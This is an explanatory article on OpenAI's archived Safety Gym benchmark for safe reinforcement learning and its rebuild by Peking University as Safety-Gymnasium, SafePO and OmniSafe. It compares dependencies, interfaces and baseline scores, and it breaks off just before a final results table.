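# University teams that maintain safety benchmarks abandoned by AI labs

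## OpenAI's Safety Gym and the end of its maintenance

Safety Gym is a collection of simulated robot tasks that OpenAI released in November 2019 as a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning. OpenAI later marked it as archived, which means the code stays public but no updates are expected. University groups, most visibly one at Peking University, rebuilt or replaced it.

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, a program that chooses actions, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment (a simulated world with its tasks and rules), receives a number called the reward after each step, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Errors that are harmless in a simulator can be dangerous on a factory floor. *Safety Gym* (2019), OpenAI's post announcing the release, gives the example of a robot arm that has not yet learned anything, moves at random and may hit someone working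 nearby.

In safe reinforcement learning, the agent learns from reward, but a separate measure of harm has to stay below a set limit. OpenAI's post explains why deducting a fixed penalty from the reward for every accident tends to go wrong. Suppose a self-driving car earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough and the fine never changes, the car earns more by driving recklessly. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, the paper behind the release, Ray, Achiam and Amodei add that too large a penalty may leave the agent unable to learn anything, and that designers cannot check beforehand how safe a given penalty will make the agent. In their approach, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets it.

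The mathematical form of this is the constrained Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process describes an environment by its states, the actions open to the agent, the reward, and the probability of each next state given the present state and action. The constrained version adds one or more cost functions, each with a limit. For their experiments Ray and colleagues fold all the costs into one and pose this problem:

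$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big]\le d$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions; $\tau$ is one episode, a run of the task from start to finish; $r_t$ and $c_t$ are the reward and the cost at step $t$; and $d$ is the cost limit. The cost is 1 at any step where the agent does something unsafe and 0 otherwise, so an episode's cost is the number of unsafe steps. Episodes last 1,000 steps, and Ray and colleagues set $d$ at 25.

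In a hypothetical example, a small robot has to reach a goal, after which a new goal appears elsewhere, until the episode ends. Circular hazards on the floor do not block the robot, but each step inside one adds 1 to its cost. Driving straight takes 100 steps per goal, 15 of them inside hazards, so the robot reaches ten goals per episode at a cost of 150. Steering around the hazards takes 125 steps per goal, 3 of them inside hazards, so it reaches eight goals at a cost of 24. An agent that maximizes only reward drives straight. A cost limit of 25 makes it steer around the hazards and reach two fewer goals, though it still spends 24 steps per episode inside them. Because the limit applies to the average cost, an agent with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 50 in the other half also meets it.

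### What OpenAI released

The benchmark combines three robots, three tasks and three difficulty levels into 27 environments. Point is a simple robot that turns and moves on a flat plane, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo is a quadruped with twelve joint controls, so it must also learn to walk. In the Goal task the robot drives to a series of positions, in Button it presses whichever button is highlighted, and in Push it moves a box into a target area. Level 0 contains nothing unsafe and exists for debugging, which is presumably why OpenAI counted only two levels in its announcement. The 18 environments at the other two levels form the benchmark proper. They contain hazards, fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons, and moving objects called gremlins, though not every object carries a cost at every level. The layout changes at random with every episode, so an agent cannot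 succeed by memorising one route. Users could also build new environments from the same parts.

"Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning", the paper that introduced Safety Gym, proposed standardising much more than the tasks. It argued that nobody could tell which methods were ahead because different papers used different environments and evaluation procedures. It proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the shared way of stating the problem, with safety requirements always separate from task performance. It also proposed scoring agents on three numbers: the final agent's reward, its cost per episode, and the cost rate, which is the total cost over the whole training run divided by the number of steps. The cost rate is included because an agent that becomes safe only after long, destructive training has not learned safely. Any agent over the cost limit ranks below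 any agent within it, whatever its reward.

Ray and colleagues left the limit to the human designer rather than building it into the environments, and they chose 25 for their own experiments. The Peking University benchmark later used the same figure.

They also answered a fundamental objection to the approach. Much of AI safety research is about objectives that people specify badly, and people have to specify cost functions too, so constraints might only move the problem. They replied that researchers can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn reward functions. They also conjectured that a learned "do not strike a human" constraint should carry over between jobs more easily than a learned description of the job.

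Alongside the environments, OpenAI released a separate algorithm library, safety-starter-agents, with code for the paper's five baselines, the published methods whose scores later work has to beat. Two of them, PPO and TRPO, are standard methods that ignore cost. Another two are "Lagrangian" versions of PPO and TRPO, which add a penalty on cost that rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. The fifth, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), recalculates its penalty from scratch at every update. Achiam had published CPO with three co-authors in 2017.

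The results left much room for improvement. Ray and colleagues scaled the scores so that unconstrained PPO has a reward and an excess cost of 1. Averaged over the 18 environments, PPO with the Lagrangian penalty cut the excess cost to 0.026 but kept only 0.24 of the reward. CPO kept 0.784 of the reward but also 0.593 of the excess cost, so it mostly failed to enforce the constraints. This result, on a harder test, contradicted the 2017 paper by Achiam, who worked on both. On Doggo, the Lagrangian version of PPO earned no reward. Ray and colleagues ran only three random seeds per environment and tuned the settings by hand, and they warned that better tuning might change the results. Doggo also took 100 million training steps per run, against 10 million for the other robots. They recommended a subset of six environments for groups with limited computing power.

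In its post, OpenAI hoped this outside research would lead to safety metrics that developers would build into their own testing and that governments might use for standards. It also hoped for shared, open systems on which companies could cooperate. The post ended by inviting readers to apply for jobs on safe exploration.

### How the software aged

A benchmark is a program that needs other programs, called dependencies, to run. Safety Gym uses MuJoCo, a physics simulator that required a commercial licence at the time, and controls it through mujoco-py, OpenAI's Python package for that purpose. A maintainer has to keep all this software working by answering users' reports of faults (called issues), reviewing changes and releasing new versions.

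It is unclear when OpenAI stopped maintaining Safety Gym. The project's README, the introductory page of its code repository, has the notice "Archive (code is provided as-is, no updates expected)" at the top, with no date or reason, in a 2024 copy in Ecosyste.ms' *Safety Gym*, an entry in an index of open-source software. The notice may have been there since the release, though the same README tells users that requests and bug fixes for the vision feature will have low priority, which suggests that OpenAI still expected to do some maintenance. The last push, or upload of changes to the repository, was on 2 April 2023. safety-starter-agents carries the same notice, according to SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, an undated profile of the project.

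Google DeepMind also stopped maintaining a safety benchmark. On 21 July 2023, it archived *ai-safety-gridworlds*, an older set of small grid-based safety tasks, on the code-hosting site GitHub. Unlike a notice in a README, archiving makes a repository read-only, so nobody can add code or report a fault.

Safety Gym's dependency on mujoco-py caused its practical problems. According to a footnote in the README of Safety-Gymnasium, the Peking University successor (reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *safety-gymnasium*), Safety Gym requires mujoco-py 2.0.2.7, which dates from 12 October 2019. That was 40 days before Safety Gym's release, so the requirement was up to date when OpenAI set it. Requiring one exact version, known as version pinning, keeps results stable because everyone runs the same physics code, but the package becomes outdated as the software around it changes.

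The same footnote gives 19 November 2021 as the date of the last commit (recorded change) to mujoco-py. The date appears beside the entry for Safety Gym and can be mistaken for the date of Safety Gym's own last change. MuJoCo 2.1 had come out a month earlier. In its later README for mujoco-py, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *mujoco-py*, OpenAI rules out support for any MuJoCo version after 2.1.0 and directs new users elsewhere. MuJoCo has included its own link to Python since version 2.1.2, and its developers promise in *Python Bindings* to keep that link current, "unlike previous Python bindings". By version 2.2.2, they were listing mujoco-py as "unmaintained" in MuJoCo's README, a copy of which Debian keeps.

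OpenAI did not archive the package's GitHub repository until between 10 and 30 May 2026. Ecosyste.ms lists the repository's last push on 10 December 2023, no commits or issue activity in the three months before August 2025, and 427 open issues.

Researchers who only wanted to run an experiment encountered all this as installation errors. mujoco-py compiles part of itself on the user's machine, so it depends on the tools installed there. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) complain in *Safety-Gymnasium* that it needs particular versions of GCC, a standard compiler, and call Safety Gym "cumbersome to install". The Farama Foundation, a non-profit that maintains a widely used set of environments, warns in its *Installation* guide that older versions of mujoco-py do not work with Cython 3, a newer release of one of those tools. Safety Gym's interface also became outdated. It follows Gym, OpenAI's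 general convention for how an agent and an environment exchange data, in which each step returns four values. Gym changed the convention in version 0.26, and the package will receive no further updates, according to the *Gym* README.

safety-starter-agents probably had a weak link of its own in TensorFlow 1, an early version of Google's software for neural networks. The evidence is indirect. Ray and colleagues based their PPO on Spinning Up, a teaching package that Achiam wrote in 2018, and a copy of Achiam's installation script on GitHub demands exactly TensorFlow 1.12, though whoever made the copy may have put that number in. The earliest entry in the library's issue list also concerns "placeholders", the empty slots through which TensorFlow 1 programs take in data. Google released TensorFlow 2, which drops placeholders from its normal way of working, in September 2019. If the inference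 holds, the library was a generation behind on the day OpenAI published it.

Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-starter-agents issues and pull requests* has twelve entries, nine of them open, and is typical of a project without a maintainer. One user cannot load a required file, and another asks for a list of the right package versions. A third user's finished bug fix had still not been accepted after about four years. The newest entry comes from a contributor to Safety-Gymnasium, who recommends OmniSafe, Peking University's algorithm library, instead.

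Anyone willing to recreate a 2019 computer setup, with the old compiler and the old MuJoCo, can presumably still run Safety Gym's published environments. People also kept finding the benchmark, although they had nobody to ask about it. The project had 460 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) in the 2024 record and 591 in March 2026, when SourcePulse's *safety-gym* showed no new issues or proposed changes over 30 days.

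### Fork, port and reimplementation

OpenAI had published Safety Gym under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute the code if they keep the copyright notice. Outsiders who wanted a working version could therefore make one without asking permission, but they had to decide how much of the old code to keep.

A team that forks a benchmark copies all of its code, including old faults and dependencies, and develops the copy separately. Existing users can switch easily because their scripts still run and their earlier scores remain comparable, but they will expect the new team to fix whatever breaks next. Few forks amount to maintenance. GitHub listed 135 forks of Safety Gym in 2024, but that number includes every personal copy made with one click.

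In a port, the new maintainer moves the same code onto different software, here from mujoco-py to MuJoCo's own Python bindings. This fixes the installation problems but may change the tasks, a risk that a fork mostly avoids. A different version of the simulator may handle collisions slightly differently, and small differences over 1,000 steps can change the cost that researchers compare against a limit of 25. Whoever ports a benchmark should therefore rerun the old baselines, which takes 100 million steps per run on Doggo.

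A reimplementation keeps the design but none of the code. Its developers write the robots, tasks and costs from scratch, perhaps on another physics engine, and so avoid the old dependencies. But the new version starts without users, and old scores no longer carry over, so the developers have to produce a full set of baselines and persuade other researchers to cite them.

Ji and colleagues at Peking University write that Safety-Gymnasium "inherits and expands" Safety Gym's tasks, but they also changed the physical parameters of the Point and Car robots to stop them from oscillating, so the robots no longer move in quite the same way. The team could not take over the package name, and OpenAI kept the repository that earlier papers point to. The task OpenAI registered as Safexp-PointGoal1-v0 became SafetyPointGoal1-v0 in Safety-Gymnasium, so anyone switching had to edit their scripts.

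## Safety-Gymnasium: Peking University's rebuilt environments

Researchers at Peking University's Institute for AI built Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of environments for safe reinforcement learning, as a successor to Safety Gym. They created its code repository on 27 January 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms, and published a paper on it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In the paper, they also introduced SafePO, their algorithm library.

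### Why the team rebuilt Safety Gym

Ji and colleagues first criticize Safety Gym's reliance on mujoco-py, which was outdated and hard to install. They wanted researchers to install the new suite with one command and spend their time on algorithms. They also found Safety Gym too small, with three robots and three tasks, and its scenes of basic geometric shapes too crude for research on agents that see through a camera. Mujoco-py also renders these scenes slowly on servers without a screen. Ji and colleagues claim that their suite renders scenes twice as fast on a CPU.

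OpenAI had already conceded the point about vision, describing it in the Safety Gym README as "fairly minimally supported" and not extensively tested. The complaint about robots and tasks is weaker, because Ray and colleagues had let users load a new robot from a file describing it. Still, a benchmark is useful because everyone runs the same tasks, and a robot that one group adds for its own experiments doesn't give other groups a score to compare with.

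In a footnote, Ji and colleagues write that they have "no intention of attacking Safety Gym" and credit it with inspiring their work. The disclaimer makes sense in a benchmark paper, where researchers have to persuade reviewers that the existing benchmark is not good enough. Here, that meant listing faults in other people's code.

### How the rebuild works

The team's main change was to replace mujoco-py with MuJoCo's own Python package, so `pip install safety-gymnasium` is the only installation step.

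Safety-Gymnasium requires exactly MuJoCo 2.3.0, Gymnasium 0.26.3 and pygame 2.1.0, according to the dependency list reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Ji and colleagues promise access to the latest MuJoCo features, but users get them only when the team changes the required version. Safety Gym became outdated under the same arrangement. In the README, also on Ecosyste.ms, the team rules out Python 3.11 for now because pygame does not work with it. The one-command installation does not include versions 1.1.0 and 1.2.0, which contain the updated vision and GPU tasks. They were too large for PyPI, the index from which pip downloads packages, so users have to download them manually from GitHub.

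The team also changed the values that an environment returns at each step. Safety Gym follows the older Gym convention of returning four values: the observation (the robot's sensor readings), the reward, a flag that marks the end of the episode, and `info`, a container for anything else. That convention has no place for a cost, so Ray and colleagues put it in `info`, with an entry for each kind of unsafe object and one for the aggregate cost.

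Gym 0.26 replaced the single flag with two, according to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API*. "Terminated" means that something in the task ended the episode, such as a robot falling over, and "truncated" means that something outside the task, usually a time limit, cut it short. Gymnasium, the Farama Foundation's successor to Gym, uses the same five values, and the Peking University team added the cost as a sixth.

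| Interface | Values returned at each step | Where the cost is |
|---|---|---|
| Safety Gym (Gym before 0.26) | observation, reward, done, info | inside info |
| Gymnasium | observation, reward, terminated, truncated, info | no standard place |
| Safety-Gymnasium | observation, reward, cost, terminated, truncated, info | a value of its own |

A training program that ignores `info` runs normally in Safety Gym but never uses the cost. In Safety-Gymnasium, the program has to accept the cost as a separate value, even if it then discards it. The sample program in Safety-Gymnasium's *Basic Usage* sets up a running total of cost next to the total of reward. General-purpose tools written for Gymnasium accept only five values and fail when they get six, so the team supplies converters in both directions. It also registers a five-value version of every environment, such as `SafetyPointGoal1Gymnasium-v0`,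 which returns the cost in `info`. PyPI's description of an early release already includes the six-value step, so the team chose it at or near the start.

In an appendix, Ji and colleagues list the faults they found in Safety Gym's code. Its simulated lidar, a sensor that reports how far away objects are, has a version called "natural lidar" that misses objects low on the ground. This probably never affected published scores, because Ray and colleagues made a different method, "pseudo-lidar", the default. Safety Gym also declares that every sensor reading can lie anywhere between minus and plus infinity. Ji and colleagues replaced this with a more informative description, though they grant that the old one only misleads users and doesn't make the code behave wrongly. Finally, Safety Gym has another version pin, on release 1.17.4 of the numerical library numpy, which causes crashes alongside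 newer packages.

Ji and colleagues' remaining complaint is that Safety Gym's cost is 0 or 1 at each step by default, which they think discards information an agent could learn from. A robot that nudges a vase incurs the same cost as one that sends it flying or one that hits two things at once. They are right about the aggregate cost, but the separate entries in `info` did show which kinds of object the robot had touched, and users could change how Safety Gym calculated each cost. In the formulas Ji and colleagues print for newly added tasks, the cost is still 0 or 1, but they don't print a new formula for the navigation tasks. That omission matters for comparisons with older results, because a limit of 25 is stricter if one step can cost more than 1.

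The team also reorganised the code for people who build their own environments. In Safety Gym, a user fills in a list of settings (which robot, which task, how many hazards) and a single large program called Engine builds the scene. In Safety-Gymnasium, agents, tasks and objects are separate modules, and a user writes a new task as a short program with its own reward function. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *About Safe RL*, each task takes no more than 100 lines on average. Writing a program is more work than changing settings, but it suits researchers who want a task that Safety Gym's designers had not thought of.

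### New robots, tasks and simulators

Safety-Gymnasium keeps the Point, Car and Doggo robots and adds two more, Racecar and Ant. Racecar moves like a real car, with dynamics from the MIT Racecar project. One control sets the speed of the rear wheels and the other sets the angle of the front wheels, so it cannot turn on the spot. Ant walks on four legs and has eight joint controls, compared with Doggo's twelve. Ray and colleagues had scaled all controls to run from −1 to 1 because, in their experience, this helps neural networks learn. Racecar's speed control runs from −20 to 20, so settings that work for the other robots may not suit it.

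Goal, Push and Button carry over from Safety Gym, and Ji and colleagues add Circle, Run and Velocity. In Circle, the robot earns reward by running around a circle, and the cost depends on how far it strays to the side:

$$R=\frac{v^{\top}[-y,\,x]}{1+\big|\,\lVert[x,y]\rVert-d\,\big|},\qquad C=\mathbf{1}\big[\,|x|>x_{\lim}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ and $y$ are the robot's coordinates, $v$ is its velocity, and $d$ is the radius of the circle. The numerator is large when the robot moves quickly around the centre, and the denominator grows as the robot drifts off the circle. The cost is 1 whenever the robot is more than $x_{\lim}$ to the left or right of the centre, so a safe agent has to follow a straight boundary on those two sides instead of the circle. Safety Gym already had a version of Circle for debugging, modelled on environments from Achiam's 2017 paper on CPO, but Ray and colleagues had left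 it out of the benchmark.

Run sends a robot across the map from a random starting direction. The Velocity tasks use standard simulated bodies, such as a one-legged hopper and a humanoid, which earn reward for moving fast but must stay under a speed limit. According to the team's README on Ecosyste.ms, researchers had long used tasks of this kind without an official library, so each group had to construct the cost itself. Ji and colleagues define this cost as the speed itself in the main text, but as 1 for each step above the limit in the appendix. Their results fit the appendix's definition, since an Ant trained without constraints has a cost of about 944, just under the 1,000 steps of a standard episode.

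For vision-based tasks, the team built more realistic scenes, such as a building site and a motor-racing track, which the agent receives as colour images with or without depth. In the hardest building-site task, the robot must move a box to a marked spot without touching fuel drums or entering restricted areas. In the Formula One task, it starts at one of seven checkpoints and must avoid barriers and fences.

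Most of the multi-agent tasks divide one robot's body among several agents. Two agents might each control two of Ant's legs, or four agents might control one each. The agents share a single reward, but each has its own costs and limits, so one agent's good behaviour cannot make up for another's violations.

Another group of tasks runs on Isaac Gym, a simulator that uses a graphics processor (GPU) to run many copies of an environment at once. Two robot hands face each other, and the right hand has to catch a falling ball and throw it to the left one. One joint of the forefinger can bend 20 degrees to either side, but each step it spends beyond 10 degrees adds 1 to the safety cost. A harder version restricts three joints of the same finger.

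Ji and colleagues tested algorithms on 54 environments: 40 navigation tasks, six velocity tasks for single agents and eight for several agents. Only 18 match the 18 constrained environments in Safety Gym, and the other 36 use a new robot, a new task or several agents. The 54 do not include Run, the vision tasks or the robot hands, so researchers who adopted those had no baseline scores from this comparison.

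### Comparing scores from 2019 and 2023

A new method's scores on the 18 environments that carry over are hard to compare with scores from 2019, mainly because the team changed the physics of Point and Car, which account for 12 of the 18.

Such a change can affect both reward and cost. The hypothetical robot in the previous section reached eight goals per episode and spent 3 steps inside hazards on the way to each, for a cost of 24. If a steadier robot wobbles less at the edge of a hazard and spends only 2 steps inside per goal, the cost falls to 16, which leaves the agent room under the limit of 25 to take a tighter route and perhaps reach a ninth goal. Anyone who compared the two scores would credit the training method with an improvement that came only from the robot.

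PointGoal1, in which Point drives to goals and avoids hazards, is a good test case because it is one of the simplest tasks in both suites. Ray and colleagues plot their PointGoal1 results but print numbers only as averages over groups of environments. The closest group is all six constrained Point tasks. Ji and colleagues print scores for PointGoal1 itself. In the table, the 2019 figures and the last two columns are relative to PPO, which ignores cost. "Excess cost" is the cost above the limit of 25.

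| Method | 2019, six Point tasks: reward | 2019, six Point tasks: excess cost | 2023, PointGoal1: raw reward | 2023, PointGoal1: raw cost | 2023, PointGoal1: reward | 2023, PointGoal1: excess cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 26.32 | 48.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.35 | 0.05 | 12.46 | 37.62 | 0.47 | 0.54 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.57 | 0.01 | 18.99 | 22.87 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
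| CPO | 1.01 | 0.35 | 20.52 | 27.44 | 0.78 | 0.11 |

The last column follows from the raw costs. For PPO-Lagrangian, for example, it is (37.62 − 25) / (48.20 − 25) = 0.54.

The table does not establish that PPO-Lagrangian became much worse at respecting the limit between 2019 and 2023, or that CPO became much better, although the figures differ in those directions. An average over six tasks can hide a bad result on one of them. The robot, the simulator and the training had also changed. Ray and colleagues used neural networks with two layers of 256 units and updated the agent after every 30,000 steps, whereas Ji and colleagues used two layers of 64 units for Point and updated after every 20,000 steps. Both teams used only a handful of random seeds.

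To check SafePO, Ji and colleagues also ran OpenAI's old algorithm library, safety-starter-agents, and the comparison helps to separate these causes. They apparently used the new environments, because the same table includes velocity tasks that Safety Gym never had. On PointGoal1, OpenAI's PPO-Lagrangian finished with a cost of about 19, well within the limit, while SafePO's version finished at about 38. OpenAI's CPO finished at about 50 and SafePO's at about 27.

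So two programs that implement the same method can differ by a factor of two on the same task. Most of the apparent change since 2019 could therefore come from the algorithms' code and settings rather than the environment. With OpenAI's code, both Lagrangian methods stay within the limit on the new PointGoal1 and CPO breaks it, as Ray and colleagues reported for the original in 2019. This is modest evidence that the rebuilt task poses roughly the same problem as the old one, but it is too coarse to show that a reward of 19 means the same thing in both.

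The 2019 curves give another rough check. On the PointGoal1 charts, the labels on the reward axis go up to 25 and those on the cost axis up to 80. The 2023 results for PPO, a reward of 26 and a cost of 48, would fit on those charts or very nearly. Some other tasks match less well:

- On CarPush1, the cost labels in 2019 stop at 80, but PPO's cost in 2023 is 181.
- On CarButton1, they stop at 300, and the 2023 figure is 399.
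- On PointPush1, the reward labels go up to 10, while the best of the nine methods in 2023 earns 4.35 and PPO only 0.82.

The 2019 charts cover five methods over the whole of training, including the early stages when agents behave worst, so random variation probably doesn't account for gaps of this size. The gaps could come from the changed robots, the new simulator, a different way of counting costs or a different version of PPO, but the published results are not enough to separate these causes. They show that PointGoal1 is one of the more favourable cases, and that a close match on one task is weak evidence of a match on the other 17.

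Scaling every score to PPO's, as Ray and colleagues did, helps with the problem if researchers run PPO again in the new suite. But the reference scores that OpenAI published for this purpose come from the old robots. The two papers also normalise cost differently. Ji and colleagues divide the whole cost by the limit, so an agent that exactly meets the limit scores 1, whereas it would score 0 in the 2019 paper. Ji and colleagues' results tables also omit the cost rate, one of the three numbers Ray and colleagues proposed for scoring agents.

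A proper test of equivalence would be straightforward. Someone would set up the same layout in both suites, replay the same actions and measure how far the robots' paths and costs diverge. They would then train agents in both with identical code and settings, using enough random seeds to tell a real difference from chance. Ji and colleagues report no such test, and it is unclear whether anyone outside the team has run one.

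### Continuation or new benchmark

In Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the team promises "good support and refactoring" of Safety Gym. Refactoring normally means reorganising code without changing what it does, but in the README, copied by Ecosyste.ms, the team writes that it "redesigned" Safety Gym.

The suite can reasonably be called a continuation of Safety Gym. It keeps all three robots, all three tasks, the same difficulty levels and the cost limit of 25, along with the hazards, vases, pillars and gremlins. Much of the work by Ji and colleagues, such as replacing mujoco-py and repairing the lidar, is what a maintainer of Safety Gym would have had to do. Someone who planned an experiment for Safety Gym but could not install it can run much the same experiment in Safety-Gymnasium.

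The argument for calling it a new benchmark is that so much else changed. Two of the three old robots move differently, two thirds of the tested environments have no counterpart in Safety Gym's benchmark, and the suite has a new interface and a second simulator. The word "unified" in the paper's title also suggests a wider aim than repair. The team combined tasks from Safety Gym with tasks from other sources, including the speed limits that other researchers had been using informally and a pair of robot hands from an earlier project.

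The second view is safer for anyone comparing scores. A method tested in Safety-Gymnasium needs to be compared with baselines also run there, preferably by the same people with the same code, rather than with baselines from 2019. The software gives the old and new tasks different names, but researchers tend to shorten them, and the task appears as PointGoal1 in both papers' results.

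## SafePO and OmniSafe: Peking University's rebuilt algorithms

Researchers who test a new method in Safety-Gymnasium also have to run the old methods there for comparison. They could install the environments with one command, but safety-starter-agents, OpenAI's library of baselines, had become outdated along with Safety Gym.

Rewriting the baselines is a large job. SafePO's *Safe Policy Optimization*, a README that survives in an outside user's fork, lists twelve methods and links them to official code where it can. Seven have code in PyTorch, a current neural network framework. PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian have code in TensorFlow 1, and one method has code in Theano, which is older still. The list gives none for CPO and RCPO. The methods also have to be trained. The sample script in OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results, trains 20 methods on six velocity tasks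 with five random seeds each, which makes 600 runs of 10 million steps.

The Peking University team started with the algorithms, opening the SafePO repository on 5 June 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, almost eight months before the Safety-Gymnasium repository. In May 2023 it submitted a paper on OmniSafe, a second and larger library, to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research*. Jiaming Ji, Borong Zhang and Jiayi Zhou share first authorship of both the OmniSafe and Safety-Gymnasium papers.

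### How a Lagrangian method works

Both libraries include PPO-Lagrangian, or PPO-Lag, which puts a price on cost. The agent maximizes its reward minus λ times its cost, where λ is the price, or Lagrange multiplier. After each round of training, the program compares the agent's average cost per episode with the limit and adjusts λ. In its simplest form the rule is:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_C-d)\big)$$

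Here $J_C$ is the average cost per episode, $d$ is the limit and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent is over the limit and falls while it is under. It never goes below zero, because a negative penalty would reward the agent for causing harm.

The hypothetical robot from the first section could drive straight, reaching ten goals at a cost of 150, or steer around the hazards, reaching eight at a cost of 24. If each goal is worth one point and λ starts at 0.001, driving straight is worth 10 − 0.15 = 9.85 and steering around about 7.98, so the robot drives straight and exceeds the cost limit by 125. With a step size of 0.0001, λ rises by 0.0125 per round and reaches 0.026 after two rounds. Driving straight is then worth 6.1 and steering around about 7.4, so the robot steers around the hazards.

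The change is temporary. The new route's cost is 1 below the limit, so λ falls by 0.0001 per round, and after about a hundred rounds it is low enough that driving straight is the better choice again. Real agents change their behaviour more gradually, but they also swing back and forth. Ji, Zhang and colleagues found in the Safety-Gymnasium paper that PPO-Lag swung between very safe and very unsafe behaviour more than CPO did.

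They also warn that the method is sensitive to its settings. The agent oscillates if λ changes too fast and takes a long time to become safe if λ changes too slowly. For single agents, SafePO starts λ at 0.001 with a learning rate of 0.035. The multi-agent version starts it at 0.00001 with a learning rate of 0.78 and uses a different update rule. A variant named CPPO-PID adjusts λ based on the current excess, the excess accumulated so far and how fast the cost is changing. In the team's tests, CPPO-PID spent less of its training in the most unsafe range than PPO-Lag did.

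CPO recalculates its penalty at every update by solving an approximate version of the whole constrained problem. This involves inverting a very large matrix, and Ji, Zhang and colleagues note that the approximations sometimes produce bad updates. Two programmers working from the same paper can therefore write code that differs in many more places with CPO than with PPO-Lag.

### SafePO: a separate file for each method

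SafePO implements each of its 16 methods in its own file. To train an agent with PPO-Lag on PointGoal1, a user runs `python ppo_lag.py --env-id SafetyPointGoal1-v0 --seed 0`. Someone who wants to know what PPO-Lag does can read `ppo_lag.py` without searching the rest of the library.

According to the README, the single-file design comes "at the expense of inheritance and code simplicity". Inheritance lets one program reuse another's code and define only what differs. Without it, every method repeats the steps it shares with the others, so a maintainer who finds a fault in a shared step has to fix it in every file. However, the Safety-Gymnasium paper describes SafePO as both single-file and built on inheritance, with PPO reusing the code of a simpler method and adding a few lines. The README and the paper may describe different versions of the library.

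Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe all 16 as safe reinforcement learning algorithms, but only ten try to respect a safety limit. The other six, including PPO and TRPO, ignore safety constraints. A benchmark needs such methods, since PPO's reward is the reference for comparing the rewards of the others.

### OmniSafe: a framework of interchangeable parts

In *OmniSafe*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2024) justify their second library by pointing to problems with OpenAI's safety-starter-agents. They say it helped later researchers, but object that OpenAI had not updated or maintained it since its release and that it relied on TensorFlow 1, which had been obsolete for years. This confirms the TensorFlow version, which the library's issue list had only suggested. They count four algorithms in OpenAI's library, although Ray and colleagues had used five.

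From this they conclude that the field still lacks a "unified and effective learning framework". They don't mention SafePO there, though their team had opened its repository eleven months before submitting the paper. The two libraries do serve different uses. SafePO suits someone who wants to read or alter one method, while OmniSafe suits someone who wants to run many methods through the same commands or combine parts of them.

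The OmniSafe team put the code that deals with the environment in a layer of its own, so that an algorithm's author doesn't have to rewrite it. That layer has two kinds of part:

- A wrapper makes a small change to what passes between agent and environment, such as scaling the agent's actions to the range that a robot accepts.
- An adapter changes how the algorithm sees the problem. In Sauté RL, for example, the agent's observation includes how much of its cost allowance remains. To switch from the ordinary constrained problem to this one, a user replaces the adapter and keeps the rest.

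Another adapter ends an episode once the cost reaches the limit. On the hardest tasks, this gives results that look suspiciously exact, such as a cost of 25.00 with a spread of 0.00 for PPO on CarButton1. Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2023) explain in a footnote to *OmniSafe*, a preprint of the same paper, that the stopping rule produces these figures. An agent that would have kept hitting things all episode can get the same cost as one that only just reached the limit.

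OmniSafe can also spread training over several processes. Each process trains its own copy of the agent in its own environments, and the processes periodically combine their updates to keep the copies alike. This shortens training but adds code that a reader has to understand before changing a method.

OmniSafe covers more kinds of learning than SafePO. Besides on-policy methods, which learn only from what the current agent has just done, it has off-policy methods that reuse older experience, model-based methods that learn to predict the environment, and offline methods that learn from a fixed set of recorded data. The preprint's list has 33 entries, but two of them, LA-MBDA and SMBPO, are still unchecked in a later README on Ecosyste.ms, so the list apparently included plans as well as finished code.

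On the *Features* page of OmniSafe's documentation, the team compares the library with five others, including SafePO and safety-starter-agents. OmniSafe has a tick in every row that isn't a percentage, while SafePO has seven crosses, including for tutorials and support for users' own environments. The team chose the rows and didn't include one for how easily a newcomer can read a method's code, which is SafePO's main advantage. The page also lists OmniSafe's test coverage, the share of its code that automatic tests run, as 97%. Such tests catch crashes and accidental changes, but they can't show that the code implements the method described in the paper unless someone writes a test for that.

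### How the team checked the methods

Safe reinforcement learning code is hard to check because a faulty program often still trains an agent without crashing. The agent performs somewhat worse, or better on some tasks. The team therefore needed an outside standard to compare its code with.

Ji, Zhang and colleagues describe three checks for SafePO. They wrote each method strictly according to its original paper, compared their code line by line with a widely accepted open-source version where one existed, and compared SafePO's scores with those of older libraries.

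The line-by-line comparison is the most direct of the three, but it requires reference code, and the README lists no official code for CPO or RCPO. OpenAI's library could serve as the reference for CPO, since Achiam worked on both. Even code that matches perfectly can behave differently, because PyTorch and TensorFlow have different defaults for whatever the programmer leaves unspecified, such as how to set a neural network's initial weights.

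The team compared OmniSafe's basic methods with those in two established general-purpose libraries, Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3, on the six velocity tasks. OmniSafe's PPO earned the highest reward on four tasks. On the swimming task it earned 113 against 274 for Stable-Baselines3, although according to the preprint, Stable-Baselines3 used settings chosen for each task, while OmniSafe used the same ones throughout. PPO and the other methods compared ignore cost, so the results support the library's basic methods but don't show whether its code for constraints is correct.

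Ji, Zhou and colleagues also say they tested their algorithms in Safety Gym and in velocity tasks to confirm that they matched the original papers. Their published scores come from Safety-Gymnasium, where the robots move differently, so readers cannot use them to repeat the check against the 2019 results.

Comparing the team's two libraries is more informative. The table gives results on PointGoal1, with standard deviations for OmniSafe. The last column converts the scores of OpenAI's code back into raw numbers, assuming the team divided every reward by the same PPO result.

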